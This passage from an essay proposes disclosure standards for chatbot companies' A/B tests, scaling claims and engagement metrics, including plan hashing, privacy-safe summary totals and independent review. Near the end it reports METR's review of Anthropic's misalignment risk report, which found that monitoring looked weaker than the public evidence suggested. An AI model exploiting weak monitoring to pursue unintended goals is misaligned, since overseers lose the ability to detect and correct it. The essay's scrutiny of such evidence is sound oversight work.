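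By that test, the missing curve comparison is a serious fault in Chai's paper but not in Meta's two papers. The main claim of the study of love reactions is that training on a user signal produced more of that signal, and a three-group A/B test is the right way to test that. Its error estimates ignore clustering by user, but Han and colleagues give the starting rate and the number of prompts, so readers can judge how much that matters. Readers can't do the same for the chart of ten earlier chatbots, because Han and colleagues withhold the numbers behind it.

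The character-chatbot report has the opposite strengths. Nie and colleagues correctly calculate their errors from each user's weekly total, but give no starting levels. They describe the product as centred on "entertainment, social connections and well-being", yet every A/B test result they report measures engagement. Readers can be confident that people used the improved versions more, but have no evidence on whether those people were better off.

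Gao and colleagues show that good disclosure can be brief. In a footnote, they explain that they trained two more reward models, both very small, and left them out because these performed near chance and did not follow the trend. Readers can then decide whether the law covers such small models. They also state the main limit of their setting, that it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Their forecast is the best evidence in the table for a scaling law, but it concerns a simulated judge and a curve that eventually turns down.

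### Secrecy, cost, privacy and speed

Companies have reasons not to publish everything on the list. Publishing starting levels would help rivals, user data are private, and a team that tests 100 models a week can't write a protocol for each. Nie and colleagues rightly describe the development of conversational AI as largely opaque, and a longer list of demands could make it more so. Chai and Meta don't have to publish, and critics can find faults only in companies that do.

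Matching the standard to the claim solves much of this problem. A company that can't run a scaling test can still report one good A/B test without claiming log-linear improvement. It can also keep its quick tests informal and write a plan only for the test that supports a published claim.

Most of the remaining objections have workable answers.

A company that doesn't want to publish its plan before the test can instead post a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. When the company later publishes the plan, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the text is the original. The company could still post hashes for twenty plans and publish only the one that worked, so it should number the plans and say how many it never published.

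If a company wants to keep its starting level secret, publishing a range is often enough. If Chai had said that 10% to 15% of its control group stayed for 30 days, readers would know that a 30.3% lift meant 3.0 to 4.5 more users in every hundred stayed that long.

**Privacy.** Irvine and colleagues say they anonymised the conversations they released, but people tell companion chatbots intimate things, and removing names leaves other identifying details in the text. Outsiders can check an A/B test from each group's results without seeing the conversations.

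Six totals per group would do more for readers with much less risk. They are the number of users, total messages, total sessions, the sum of each user's squared messages, the sum of each user's squared sessions, and the sum of each user's messages times sessions. With them, anyone can calculate messages per session, r, and its squared standard error by the delta method:

[Var(m) − 2r Cov(m, s) + r² Var(s)] / (n s̄²).

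Here m and s are the numbers of messages and sessions for one user, s̄ is the average number of sessions, and n is the number of users. Suppose 10,000 users average 60 messages in 4 sessions, with standard deviations of 90 and 4 and a correlation of 0.8. Then r is 15 messages per session, with a standard error of 0.14, or 0.9%. The lift between two such groups has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, which already accounts for the similarity between one user's sessions. No one could reconstruct a conversation from these totals.

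The scaling test described above would take about half a day's conversations at Chai's 2022 size, and its labels are nearly free. The long-run results take a month to collect, but the company can keep releasing models in the meantime, as long as it leaves the test groups alone. A start-up with a few thousand users can't measure a curve precisely however much it spends, so it should make a smaller claim.

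Some evidence will still stay secret. The best compromise then is for outsiders to review the withheld material and publish their own conclusion. Developers of advanced AI have begun to allow this for safety claims. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) was low as of July 2026. On 20 October 2026, the evaluation group METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

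METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

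A similar review of a chatbot company would be simpler because most of the questions have numerical answers. The reviewers would need the full list of tests, the starting levels, the original plans and the results by user. They could then report their findings without revealing how many people use the app. For example, they could say that the company ran forty tests and published six, or that the curve still looks straight when they include the missing points.

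If the company chooses both the reviewers and the files they see, it can select evidence for them just as it can for the public. Reviewers should be able to request any test on the list, publish a negative verdict without the company's approval, and state what they requested but did not receive.
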